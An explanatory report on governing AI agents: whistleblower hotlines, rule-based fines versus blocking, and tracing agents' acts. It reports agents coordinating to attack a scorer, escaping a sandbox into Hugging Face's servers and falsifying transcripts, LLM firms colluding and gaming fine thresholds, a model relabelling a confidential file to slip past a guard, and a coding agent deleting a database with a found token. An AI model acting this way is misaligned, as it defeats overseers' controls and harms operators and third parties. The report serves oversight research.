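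A report to a human could have made a large difference. An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board on the morning of 10 July, about 19 hours before it found a way to extract files from the company's servers. A message to Hugging Face in those hours could have led the company to replace the credentials. A message that mentioned OpenAI would also have spared Hugging Face a week of not knowing whose agents had attacked it.

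The lack of a reporting channel was probably not the main reason OpenAI's agents stayed silent, although DeepMind's agents had one and some remarks in the transcripts suggest that it mattered. OpenAI's agents had found their way onto the internet and into another company's servers, so a missing channel is unlikely to have made reporting impossible. If it had been the main obstacle, more of them would presumably have thought about reporting before giving up. An agent might still be more likely to think of reporting if its instructions mentioned somewhere to report.

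Incentives may explain more. In DeepMind's swarm, a cheat took problems away from honest agents, and reopening the pool, as prover-phi demanded, would have given those agents another chance. On OpenAI's board, agents worked together to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped that research into the scorer would help all of them. An agent that alerted a human would have lost its best chance of success. Ye and Steinhardt's finding that agents report strategically is consistent with this explanation, though nobody can tell from one run how much of the DeepMind whistleblowers' indignation was self-interest.

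Agents are also influenced by what other agents do. Resistance grew at DeepMind after one agent protested publicly, while agents arriving at OpenAI's board found many others already attacking. Over 90% of the 533 agents active there during the attack quickly joined it. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

The models also differed. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model that METR describes as highly persistent, and one researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate whether that training contributed. A difference in rules is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI's agents were also forbidden to complete the task in other ways and told they would fail if they did.

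The gap is partly due to the two studies counting different things. DeepMind's whistleblowers include agents that complained only to other agents, a standard that would also cover the agent that called for containment on OpenAI's board. METR looked for agents that turned to humans. The AI agents that did the searching ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The reasons given for the silence are tentative because they come from one of these agents. The count is more reliable, at least for comparison, because the search would have had to miss hundreds of cases for the true rate to be near 63%.

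Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model several versions of an impossible task, with and without a reporting channel, and with cheating that either harms or helps the other agents. If the channel alone raised reporting substantially, hotlines would be an easy improvement.

### Two hotlines

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) announced the two hotlines on 16 September. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, built the AI Contact Hotline. He had worked on METR's investigation, so he had seen how rarely the agents considered telling anyone. His hotline is meant for agents in closed test environments and passes their reports to human researchers. Groups of agents that coordinate on something unauthorised are of particular interest, according to Diario Popular.

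The AI Agent Hotline, at agenthotline.ai, is for agents with ordinary internet access. An agent needs neither a browser nor an email account to use it, and can mark its report as public. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* attributes both sites to security researchers but does not name anyone behind this one. Any company deciding whether to let its agents use the hotline would want to know who reads the reports.

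Humans can file reports on both sites. The AI Agent Hotline also offers developers a ready-made instruction to add to their agents' prompts, under which agents must immediately report credible evidence of unauthorised access, a security breach or misuse of login details. This makes reporting part of the task, which addresses the problem of agents that thought it was not.

When Heute described the hotlines, they had received three reports from agents. Two were about the Hugging Face incident, and the third was about an incident that was not yet public. If the first two arrived after the September launch, they came about two months too late to warn anyone, and an agent could have written them after reading the news. The third may be more valuable, but outsiders cannot judge it until someone publishes the details. Three reports are too few to show whether agents will use a hotline when it matters.

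A hotline can work even if very few agents are willing to use it, because a large conspiracy has many witnesses. Suppose each of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board had independently had a 0.1% chance of alerting a human. The probability of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

The agents ran on the same models and read the same messages, so their decisions were far from independent. If one of them sees no reason to report, most of the others probably won't either. A hotline would benefit from witnesses that run on different models or work for different companies.

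### False reports and confidential data

Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* raises the main objections to the hotlines: an agent can be wrong, and someone can manipulate its report. It concludes that people should verify every report before relying on it. A report can be false without anyone intending harm, as when an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented murder tip.

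When violations are rare, even a low rate of mistaken reports can also leave a hotline with more false reports than correct ones. Suppose companies add the reporting instruction to 1,000,000 agent runs, and the agents in 100 of them witness a real violation. If 63% of those witnesses report it, as in DeepMind's swarm, and one in 10,000 of the other agents files a mistaken report, the hotline receives 63 correct reports and about 100 false ones. About 39% of the reports are then correct, which a small team could handle. If only 0.5% of witnesses report, fewer than one report in 100 will be correct. Telling agents to report immediately would probably increase both kinds of report, and nobody has published figures on which would grow faster.

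Checking a report is harder for a hotline than for a platform. Ye and Steinhardt's verifier could read the accused agent's recent actions, but an outside hotline has only what the reporter sends unless the developer shares its logs. Logs attached to a report are not conclusive evidence, since some of OpenAI's agents learned to falsify parts of their transcripts.

The hotline may not know who is reporting, so one agent or person could send several reports under different names to make an accusation look corroborated. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created false identities and contacted real people during a British government test, so this risk is plausible.

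OpenAI's agents had this problem on their own message board. After one accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. METR counted 429 signed messages by 13 July, but also found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures could let a hotline recognise a source that had been right before and give its reports priority, but the hotline could not tell from them who the source was or whether its latest report was true.

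An agent that reports to an outside hotline may itself cause a data breach, because its evidence may include customer records, passwords or a company's unreleased work. The risk is greater if the agent marks the report as public. Contacting a hotline from a closed test environment may also break the rules of the test. A developer could reasonably object that it does not want agents to learn that they may leave their confinement when they have a good reason.

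Human whistleblowers need confidentiality mainly to protect themselves. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) describes a portal opened by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, where people who work in AI can confidentially report unsafe conduct. An agent has no salary or career to protect, but a developer that disliked its agents' reports could train them to stop reporting, and outsiders might never find out.

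*AIs as Whistleblowers* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which an agent reports evidence of misconduct through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without telling the user. The essay notes that agents working inside a company can often read its files and staff messages, and that AI monitors can read the logs of people and other AI systems. It leaves open whether current systems can report effectively, but predicts that developers could train them to investigate suspicious evidence and report it when appropriate.

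An internal channel keeps secrets inside the company and lets whoever checks the report see the relevant records, but it is of little use if nobody responds. DeepMind's agents had an internal channel that no one was reading, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a correct warning from their own monitor. An agent could try the internal channel first and go to an outside hotline only if nobody answered within a set time. This would limit unnecessary disclosures, but during a fast-moving attack the wait could do more harm than the disclosure.

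Companies may also hesitate to create a record of what their agents tell them. TRT Haber reports that on 10 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. An internal channel would record when a company first received a warning, and investigators could compare that date with the day the company told the government.

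## Written rules with automatic penalties, and rules that block the act

A hotline passes a report to people, who must still decide what to do. That can take too long when cheating spreads as fast as it did in DeepMind's swarm. Software can respond within seconds if someone has written down in advance what agents may not do. It can block a forbidden act, or let it happen and impose a penalty.

### Electronic institutions

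Computer scientists were already comparing these two options about twenty years ago, when they were building electronic institutions. These are sets of machine-readable rules for programs with different owners that have to deal with each other, such as bidders in an online auction. The rules specify which roles exist, what messages each role may send and at what stage.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented software that could run any such institution from its written specification. The software relayed the agents' interactions, so it could apply the rules regardless of who had built the agents. Each agent communicated through a program called a governor, which passed on only the messages that the rules allowed at that point. For example, it would not pass on a bid made before the auction opened.

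Specialists call this kind of blocking "regimentation" and reserve "enforcement" for detecting violations and penalising them. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional rules, gives two drawbacks. Blocking works only where designers can build the constraint, and it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who must exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), who included one of AMELI's designers, complained that existing electronic institutions mostly constrained agents and so severely limited their autonomy, and proposed an extension that would enforce norms more flexibly. *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena* also describes both options but concentrates on designing penalties.

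Anyone who deploys AI agents now faces the same choice between making violations impossible and penalising them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that software can check a building's design against regulations once, before construction. Agents that make daily decisions about the building need continuous checks.

### A public rulebook for agents

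Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues adapted the electronic institution to agents built on language models in *Institutional AI* (January 2026). They argue that training and prompts may not restrain a capable agent that gains by ignoring them, so the restraint should come from outside the agent, through rules that change what it stands to gain.

The design starts from a "governance graph", which lists the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. Each move has a trigger and can also have a penalty, a duration and a waiting period before it can happen again. An agent that returns to compliance can move back to active.

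A public document called the manifest sets out the graph and the rules in machine-readable form. Each rule states whom it governs, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. For example, every firm in a market must choose its output independently, and if market data indicate collusion, the firm's status changes from active to warned. Prompts usually don't specify a consequence, so an agent faces no penalty for ignoring them.

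Two programs apply the manifest. The Oracle looks for violations, and the Controller imposes only the sanctions that the manifest lists. The institution records every action in a permanent log, where entries can be added but not changed. An auditor can use a digital fingerprint of the manifest to check which version of the rules applied.

The Oracle reads only public records, such as actions and messages, not the agent's internals. The same institution can therefore govern agents from any developer, and a regulator can inspect the rules without seeing anyone's model. The Oracle could also use peer reports as evidence if it verified them. But two agents that coordinate through a private channel may leave public records that look ordinary.

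Designers must also decide how complicated to make the graph. A graph with two standings, active and suspended, needs only about three settings, but it treats a minor pricing anomaly like a deliberate cartel. A graph with four standings can respond in proportion, but it needs at least eighteen settings, any of which the designer can get wrong.

### The fine that would deter a duopoly

Pierucci and colleagues show that breaking a rule leaves an agent worse off if the sanction exceeds the largest possible gain and every violation is sanctioned. If some violations go unpunished, the sanction must be larger to deter agents from breaking the rule.

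A market with two firms illustrates the amounts. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm chooses the most profitable quantity given the other's output, each makes 30 units. The price is then 40, and each firm makes a profit of (40 − 10) × 30 = 900.

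The two firms would earn most together by making 45 units in total. The price would rise to 55, and each firm would earn (55 − 10) × 22.5 = 1,012.5. Collusion is therefore worth 112.5 a round to each firm. If a colluding firm is penalised in a quarter of rounds, the penalty s deters it when

0.25 × s > 112.5, so s > 450.

Collusion shrinks the gap between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay by 787.5 a round, seven times one firm's gain. A penalty based on the gain can therefore deter collusion without matching the harm. If competing firms also face a 5% chance of being penalised by mistake, the penalty needed rises to more than 562.5, and each honest firm loses about 28 a round on average.

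Pierucci and colleagues also argue that an institution is easier to verify than its agents. Checking how every pair of agents interacts becomes much harder as their number grows, but a designer can verify the graph once for any population. The duopoly example suggests a problem with this argument. If a third identical firm enters, competing firms earn 506.25 each and colluding firms 675, so the gain rises to 168.75 and the penalty must exceed 675. A fine of 500 would deter two firms but not three, so someone would have to check the size of the sanctions again even though the graph was the same.

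### Language models in a Cournot market

The companion experiment, in another paper with the main title *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), is based on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). In the 2024 study, language models ran two firms that each made two products. One firm could make the first product more cheaply, and the other could make the second more cheaply. The models were not told to collude and did not communicate directly, but they soon divided the market, each specialising in its cheaper product.

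Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing had 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition:

- In the ungoverned condition, the prompt told firms to maximise long-run profit and set no rules about competition.
- In the "constitutional" condition, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms. No penalty followed a violation.
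- In the institutional condition, an Oracle and a Controller applied a manifest, and every round each firm received a notice of its standing and its competitor's.

The Oracle was a simple program with fixed thresholds. It checked for simultaneous changes in output, outputs that stayed unusually similar, high concentration and specialisation. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of recovery earned a credit towards a lower fine. In the one-product duopoly above, a 35% fine would take 354 from a colluding firm, which is too little to deter collusion if the firm is fined in only a quarter of rounds. A 75% fine would take 759, which is enough.

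Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing two measures with their values for competing firms. The first was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms share a market equally and 1 when one firm has it all. The second was the coefficient of variation of a firm's output across products (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which rises as the firm specialises.

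| Result | Ungoverned | Prompt only | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition made little difference overall and may have backfired with GPT-5 Mini, whose average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

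It is hard to credit the fines with the improvement, because firms under review or penalty also received notices to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying directly lowers the score. The constitutional prompt also prohibited specialisation, but it did not include updates each round on how a firm was doing or how it could recover. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would show how much the fines mattered. The threat also failed to deter many firms, since the Controller imposed 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

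The false positive rate is unknown because no group of firms was known to be competing honestly. The institution warned or penalised someone in 81 of the 90 runs. It may have corrected real collusion in most of them, but some of its signals could also flag honest firms. For example, two honest competitors with equal costs would settle on equal, steady outputs, the pattern that the similarity signal is meant to detect.

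### Market division and harm to customers

The grade measures how firms divide a market, which is not the same as what customers pay. The demand and costs in Lin and colleagues' study show how far the two can diverge. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and each firm paid 40 a unit for its cheaper product and 50 for the other. Applying the grading rules to four patterns of output gives:

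| Each firm's output (cheaper product, dearer product) | Price | Profit per firm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Complete division: 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Lopsided but high output: 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| Competitive mix cut by a quarter: 35 and 20 | 72.5 | 1,588 | 0 |

Complete division, the most profitable form of collusion, correctly receives the worst grade. Firms that make 80 and 5 units receive it too, although their customers pay less than under competition. This matters because Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on a split of about 80 to 5. If both firms cut output of both products by a quarter, customers pay the highest price in the table, but the grade is 0 because market shares and specialisation do not change.

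An agent that learned what triggered the fines could move from the second pattern to the fourth. The Oracle might detect the simultaneous cut, but a gradual one would be harder to detect. Total profits fell by 16% under the institution, which suggests firms did not generally find this strategy, though the fines may account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds can encourage this kind of gaming.

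### Six regimes for a confidential file

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written prohibition with penalties. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared written prohibitions with rules that block the act. In the main experiment, published in August, a planning agent at organisation Alpha has a confidential file and needs a specialist to complete a task. It can use a specialist at Alpha or a more attractive one at another organisation, Beta. It may send the file to Beta only after getting approval or, in some scenarios, after removing the sensitive content by an authorised method.

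Using the outside specialist is always worth 10 points without approval and 9 with approval. The inside route is worth between 2 and 10, depending on the scenario. Abdullah X ran 96 scenarios with four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) under each of six regimes, for 384 runs per regime.

| Regime | What restrains the agent | Runs with a realised violation | Tasks completed without one |
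|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | Nothing | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Concise prompt | A brief rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Constitutional prompt | A detailed rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Provenance prompt | A detailed rule and the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Local guard | Software that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Provenance guard | Software that checks the original permission and any authorised change | 0 | 95.6% |

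An attempted violation means that the agent chose a forbidden action, and a realised violation means that the action took effect. No violations were realised under either the constitutional prompt or the provenance guard. Agents given the prompt never attempted any. Agents under the guard attempted violations in 51 runs, about as many as the 46 runs with violations under no institution, but the guard blocked them all. The guard therefore contained the agents without making them noticeably more compliant, so their behaviour would have offered little protection if the guard had failed.

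After a block, the agent kept control and could choose a different action, and in 44 of the 51 runs it went on to complete the task properly. A guard that ended every risky run would also have had no violations, but those 44 tasks would not have been completed.

The written prohibition worked here but failed in the Cournot market. One likely reason is that the confidentiality rule was easier to apply. It specified which transfers were forbidden and required the agent to ask for approval if it needed an outside specialist. A firm told to maximise profit had to judge when specialising in its cheaper product became market division. The agent also had less to gain from breaking the confidentiality rule, which earned at most one point more than getting approval. The two experiments also used different models, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

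A true violation rate of nearly 1% could still produce zero violations in 384 runs, and each combination of model, scenario and regime had only one run. The 5,280 runs in Abdullah X's suite, including several smaller experiments, cost about $3 in model use, so repeating the important ones many times would be cheap.

### When the guard reads the wrong record

All 22 violations under the local guard came from scenarios in which an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, could switch its visible label from forbidden to allowed, although Alpha's original restriction still applied. The local guard read the label and let the file through. In the same 96 runs, the provenance guard let nothing through, because it checked the original restriction and accepted only authorised changes to it.

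Abdullah X built this weakness into the local guard on purpose, so the experiment measured whether agents would use it without anyone suggesting it. DeepSeek used it in 18 of 24 runs and Mistral in 4, while the other two models never did. In one run, DeepSeek recognised that the current policy blocked the outside route, relabelled the file and sent it. A follow-up tested three more models on the scenarios with the strongest conflict, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations under the local guard in 25% of runs. The guard's instructions told agents which label it checked, and agents might have found the weakness less often without that information.

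An outdated record would cause the same failure. If Alpha withdrew an approval and the label did not change, the local guard would keep allowing the transfer. A provenance guard would avoid this only if someone promptly recorded the withdrawal in the history it reads.

Restrictions can also get lost as data passes between agents. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes an order-handling agent that passes a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. Both handovers pass their checks, because the first does not send the data abroad and the second does not show where the data came from. In the paper's test, with five agents and deliberately inserted violations, a dashboard that recorded events but took no automatic action prevented 27.1% of violations.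 Checks on individual agents prevented 78.8%, and the paper's own system, which tracked data across agents, prevented 98.3%.

Fair penalties also depend on good records. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, simulated a mining settlement in which saboteurs cut supports at night and a fixed procedure later decided who or what had caused each collapse. The procedure originally skipped a close examination if someone had already marked the rock face as failing. One rule was then changed so that each warning included the reading it replaced, and a sudden overnight deterioration triggered a close examination. Among 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 and correct findings rose from 35 to 75. If each accusation had led to a fine, the change would have prevented 40 wrongful fines.

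### Choosing between blocking and penalising

Blocking works even on agents that are not deterred by penalties or do not understand them. In the same simulated settlement, a permanent ledger accepts or rejects every act according to the state of the world. Marsden and colleagues gave some of the inhabitants false information, which led them to make 5,455 invalid attempts, all of which the ledger rejected. The inhabitants still wasted about 900 actions in each run because they had no way to learn from a rejection.

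Those inhabitants were not trying to get around the ledger, and Marsden and colleagues make no claim about agents that are. Abdullah X's agents could choose from only a short list of actions, which did not include attacking the guard. OpenAI's agents had much more freedom in July 2026, and they escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. A block is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, so someone still has to monitor for acts that get past it.

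To block an act, a designer must also control the means of carrying it out and describe the act precisely in advance. The freight company's supplier could set the shared folder to block any deletion of the supplier's records without recorded approval. This would have saved the records in the earlier example. It would also have delayed a deletion that the supplier's manager had requested by email, until somebody recorded the approval. Deleted records are hard to restore and leaked data is hard to make private again, so a delay usually does less harm than the deletion or leak.

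Penalties suit acts that are harmful only in some circumstances or as part of a pattern. For example, no single output in a Cournot market is collusive on its own. A market operator could require each firm in the one-product duopoly to make at least 30 units, but it would have to know demand and costs to set that minimum, and update it whenever they changed. Letting firms choose their output and investigating suspicious patterns afterwards is easier. The operator can also refund a mistaken fine, though it can't restore the business a firm lost while suspended.

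However, a penalty comes after the harm, and it deters only an agent that notices it and has something to lose. The firms in the Cournot experiment met both conditions because they had instructions to maximise profit and received notices of their fines. An agent working on a single task with no budget of its own may meet neither, though the institution can still suspend it.

Software can also combine penalties with blocking. Pathak and Jain's system can allow an action, send an alert, flag it, redirect it or cut off the agent, and it responds more strongly to repeated violations. When they limited the system to allowing or denying actions, the false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because it had to deny many borderline actions that were legitimate. With the full range of responses, those actions presumably received a milder response, so part of the improvement comes from mistakes doing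 less harm.

Publishing the rules, as Institutional AI requires, can lead agents to treat a limit as a target. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, agents requested shares of a limited computing resource, and no request could exceed 30 units. When the agents could see that limit, the number that asked for exactly 30 despite needing less rose from 2 to 16 out of 256 when their goal was the welfare of the whole group, and from 0 to 7 when it was their own payoff. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to zero. Firms could similarly collude just below a published threshold for fines.

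### Harms that no rule describes exactly

In Abdullah X's experiment, the environment could always determine whether a file had crossed from Alpha to Beta without permission. Pathak and Jain used 25 written policies and inserted the violations themselves. These tests are good evidence that software can apply an exact rule quickly and consistently if it reads the right record. They provide much less evidence about harms such as misleading a customer or favouring certain applicants, for which nobody has an exact test.

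The difficulty appears even in a rule as plain as keeping European customers' personal data in Europe. Pathak and Jain's system prevented 99.7% of violations on 12,000 realistic records, and about 35% of the remaining failures involved data that was hard to classify as personal or not. The rule was exact, but applying it required judging what the data meant. Where a rule forbids "unfair" or "deceptive" conduct, almost every case requires such a judgement. A language model can make these judgements, but it has the same problems with false positives and low precision as any other monitor.

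A designer can sometimes replace a vague harm with a measurable substitute, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did for collusion. This makes automatic enforcement possible again, but it may penalise harmless conduct and miss harm that takes another form. The firms in the table whose customers paid 72.5 are an example of such missed harm. Checking the substitute against the harm itself, here prices, would reveal these gaps before agents found them.

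Rules also tend to cover only what their writers have thought of. Abdullah X's detailed prompt included a warning that relabelling, translating or summarising a file does not lift its restriction, and no agent given it broke the rule. Agents broke the rule in 27 runs with the concise prompt, which lacked that warning but also differed in other ways. The detailed prompt's writers knew which loophole the experiment contained. A harder test would give agents a way round the restriction that neither the prompt's writers nor the guard's designer had anticipated, and then count both attempts and violations.

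## Tracing an act and deciding who is penalised

In the experiments with automatic penalties, the software could always identify which agent had acted. The Cournot market had two firms, and neither could leave and return under another name. Outside a simulation, an enforcer may see an order, a login or an edit to a web page without knowing whose agent was responsible. Attribution took nine days in the Hugging Face case, even though two well-equipped companies were comparing evidence by the end.

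Even when an act has been traced perfectly, someone must still decide who should bear the penalty. It could fall on the agent, the company that used it, the company that built the model, or any firm in between. These parties differ in how much they can lose and in what they can change.

### Identifiers, logs and live monitoring

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three ways of learning where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. An agent identifier tells other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. It resembles a watermark on an AI-generated image, but it has to cover everything the agent does, including its requests to outside services. Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens, and activity logs record it for later. If the freight company's agents had attached identifiers to their requests, the supplier could have worked out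 which of the three agents on the shared login had deleted its records. The freight company's log might then have shown who had asked for the deletion.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, extended the idea to shared systems outside the agents that influence what they do, much as traffic lights and speed cameras influence drivers. The paper groups these systems by function:

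| Function | Proposed systems |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company; certification of an agent's properties; agent IDs |
| Interaction | Separate channels for agents' traffic; ways for people to intervene in an agent's actions; protocols for communication between agents; devices that enforce agents' commitments |
| Response | Incident reporting; rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions |

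Identity binding matters most for penalties. It links an authenticated legal identity to an agent or a particular action, as a vehicle registry links a number plate to an owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. This would also avoid relying on information attached to the agent's output, since people can strip out metadata and sometimes remove watermarks.

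An ID must also specify exactly what it identifies. Chan and colleagues use the "agent instance" as the unit, meaning one running copy of a model with its own user, history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, so a company with a well-behaved agent would reasonably object to losing access because another company's instance had broken a rule.

Companies will probably invest in rollback systems, which undo their own agents' mistakes, before they help others trace those agents. A company benefits from a rollback system as soon as it installs one, whatever anyone else does, while identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them.

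### What companies have built

Some of this infrastructure now exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes two technical standards that are maturing quickly. The Model Context Protocol specifies how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol specifies how they communicate with each other. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID help companies identify their agents and manage the agents' access. In September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched a platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave it.

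According to Blycha and colleagues, these systems can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether whoever gave it permission had the authority to do so. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap". At the freight company, for example, a valid login would prove that the agent could reach the shared folder, but not that anyone had the right to let it delete a supplier's records.

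An identifier issued by one company is also of little use to another that does not recognise it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the remaining gaps. It divides deployments into three tiers. A company that owns every agent in a system can impose IDs and logs on all of them. In a marketplace shared by several companies, participants have to agree on the rules. On the open internet, no central authority can require IDs or logs.

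Legislators could fill part of the gap by making registration compulsory. A US discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act proposed a registration framework in June 2026, but the news site Forkast reports that it has not been enacted.

### One purchase, five sets of records

Suppose the freight company uses an agent to keep its depots stocked. The agent orders 200 litres of an industrial solvent from an online wholesaler. At checkout, it ticks "yes" to a question about whether the buyer holds a licence for the chemical, although the company has no licence. A depot worker opens a drum without the right equipment and ends up in hospital.

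The freight company bought the agent from a software vendor, which had built it on another company's model. The agent chose the solvent on the advice of a price-comparison agent run by a fifth company. Each of the five could hold part of the explanation:

| Organisation | Records it could hold | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | The account, the order and the ticked box | Whether a person or an agent ticked the box, and why |
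| Price-comparison service | The question it received and its recommendation | What the purchasing agent did next |
| Freight company | The task it set, the agent's permissions and any staff approval | The comparison agent's reasons, and how the vendor designed the product |
| Software vendor | The agent's standing instructions, including one to complete checkouts without asking | Whether the freight company had a licence |
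| Model developer | The model's training, and its inputs and outputs if the developer kept them | The delivery and the injury |

The company that runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, as Chan and colleagues note, but it may choose not to store the inputs, to protect users' privacy. The provider of an outside service sees only the activity that involves that service. An investigator who starts with the wholesaler can easily trace the order to the freight company, because the order includes an account and a delivery address. To go further, the investigator needs each company to open its records, either voluntarily or under a court order.

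The records also have no identifier in common. The model developer may have handled millions of requests that night, and it can't use the wholesaler's order number to find the right one. If an identifier had travelled with the request from the model to the checkout page, the investigator could have asked each company for the matching entries. Pathak and Jain's test had already shown the value of following data across agents instead of checking each agent separately.

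Even complete records would not settle who was to blame. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's main database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the backups were lost too.

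Attribution was easy because PocketOS knew whose agent it was, but any of several parties could have prevented the loss. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, the token allowed the deletion, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. The agent later wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, but this does not help divide responsibility among the parties.

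### Copies, fragments and private models

People can make tracing harder by dividing a task among agents. If the wholesaler limits each customer to 20 litres of solvent, ten copies of the purchasing agent could each open an account and order 20 litres. The wholesaler would see ten customers making permitted purchases. Identity binding would reveal that one company was buying 200 litres, but names that agents choose for themselves would not. The agents on the German wiki used thousands of such names.

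An agent can also create other agents. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody had a way to tell when this had happened. If a sub-agent places the order and then shuts down, its memory may disappear with it, so an investigator would need a log kept somewhere else.

Penalties are also weaker when a barred agent is cheap to replace. If a new agent account costs $20 in staff time to set up, barring the old one amounts to a $20 fine. Tying accounts to a company makes barring a much heavier penalty, because the wholesaler can bar all of the company's agents.

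Identity binding is hardest to impose on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No provider sees what these models do, and users can remove any identifier the software adds. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments, but that would not cover a model on somebody's desktop. Websites could turn away agents without an ID, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look like a person, so a strict website would have to ask people for identification as well.

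Banning private models would also have costs, since Hugging Face relied on one to investigate the July break-in.

Logs can also expose private data. A full record of the solvent purchase might include employees' messages, prices negotiated with other suppliers and the injured worker's name. Anyone who held such records for a whole economy would know a great deal about everyone in it, and *Visibility into AI Agents* cites this concentration of power as a reason to study such measures further before adopting them.

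### How the US stock market traces orders

The US stock market already traces acts across organisations on an enormous scale. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) follows orders for stocks and options from the customer through brokers and exchanges, including any changes and cancellations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, required the exchanges to build it after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Investigators had to reconstruct those events from separate records. Brokers and exchanges now report in a standard format and synchronise their clocks.

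The CAT has cost far more to run than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) reports a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year and a 2025 budget of over $248 million. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In April 2026 the SEC attributed the overrun partly to much heavier trading than it had expected. Anyone planning a similar record of agents' actions would have even less basis for predicting volume.

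In January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment that ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the CAT, because it concluded that the benefits of collecting this private data no longer justified the risks. Each customer now has a code, which the SEC says has proved effective for identifying people uniquely and consistently. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* describes a table that lets regulators match these codes to account identifiers at brokers. An investigator can therefore see that orders placed through three brokers came from the same customer, and then ask a broker for the name. A registry of agents could work in much the same way.

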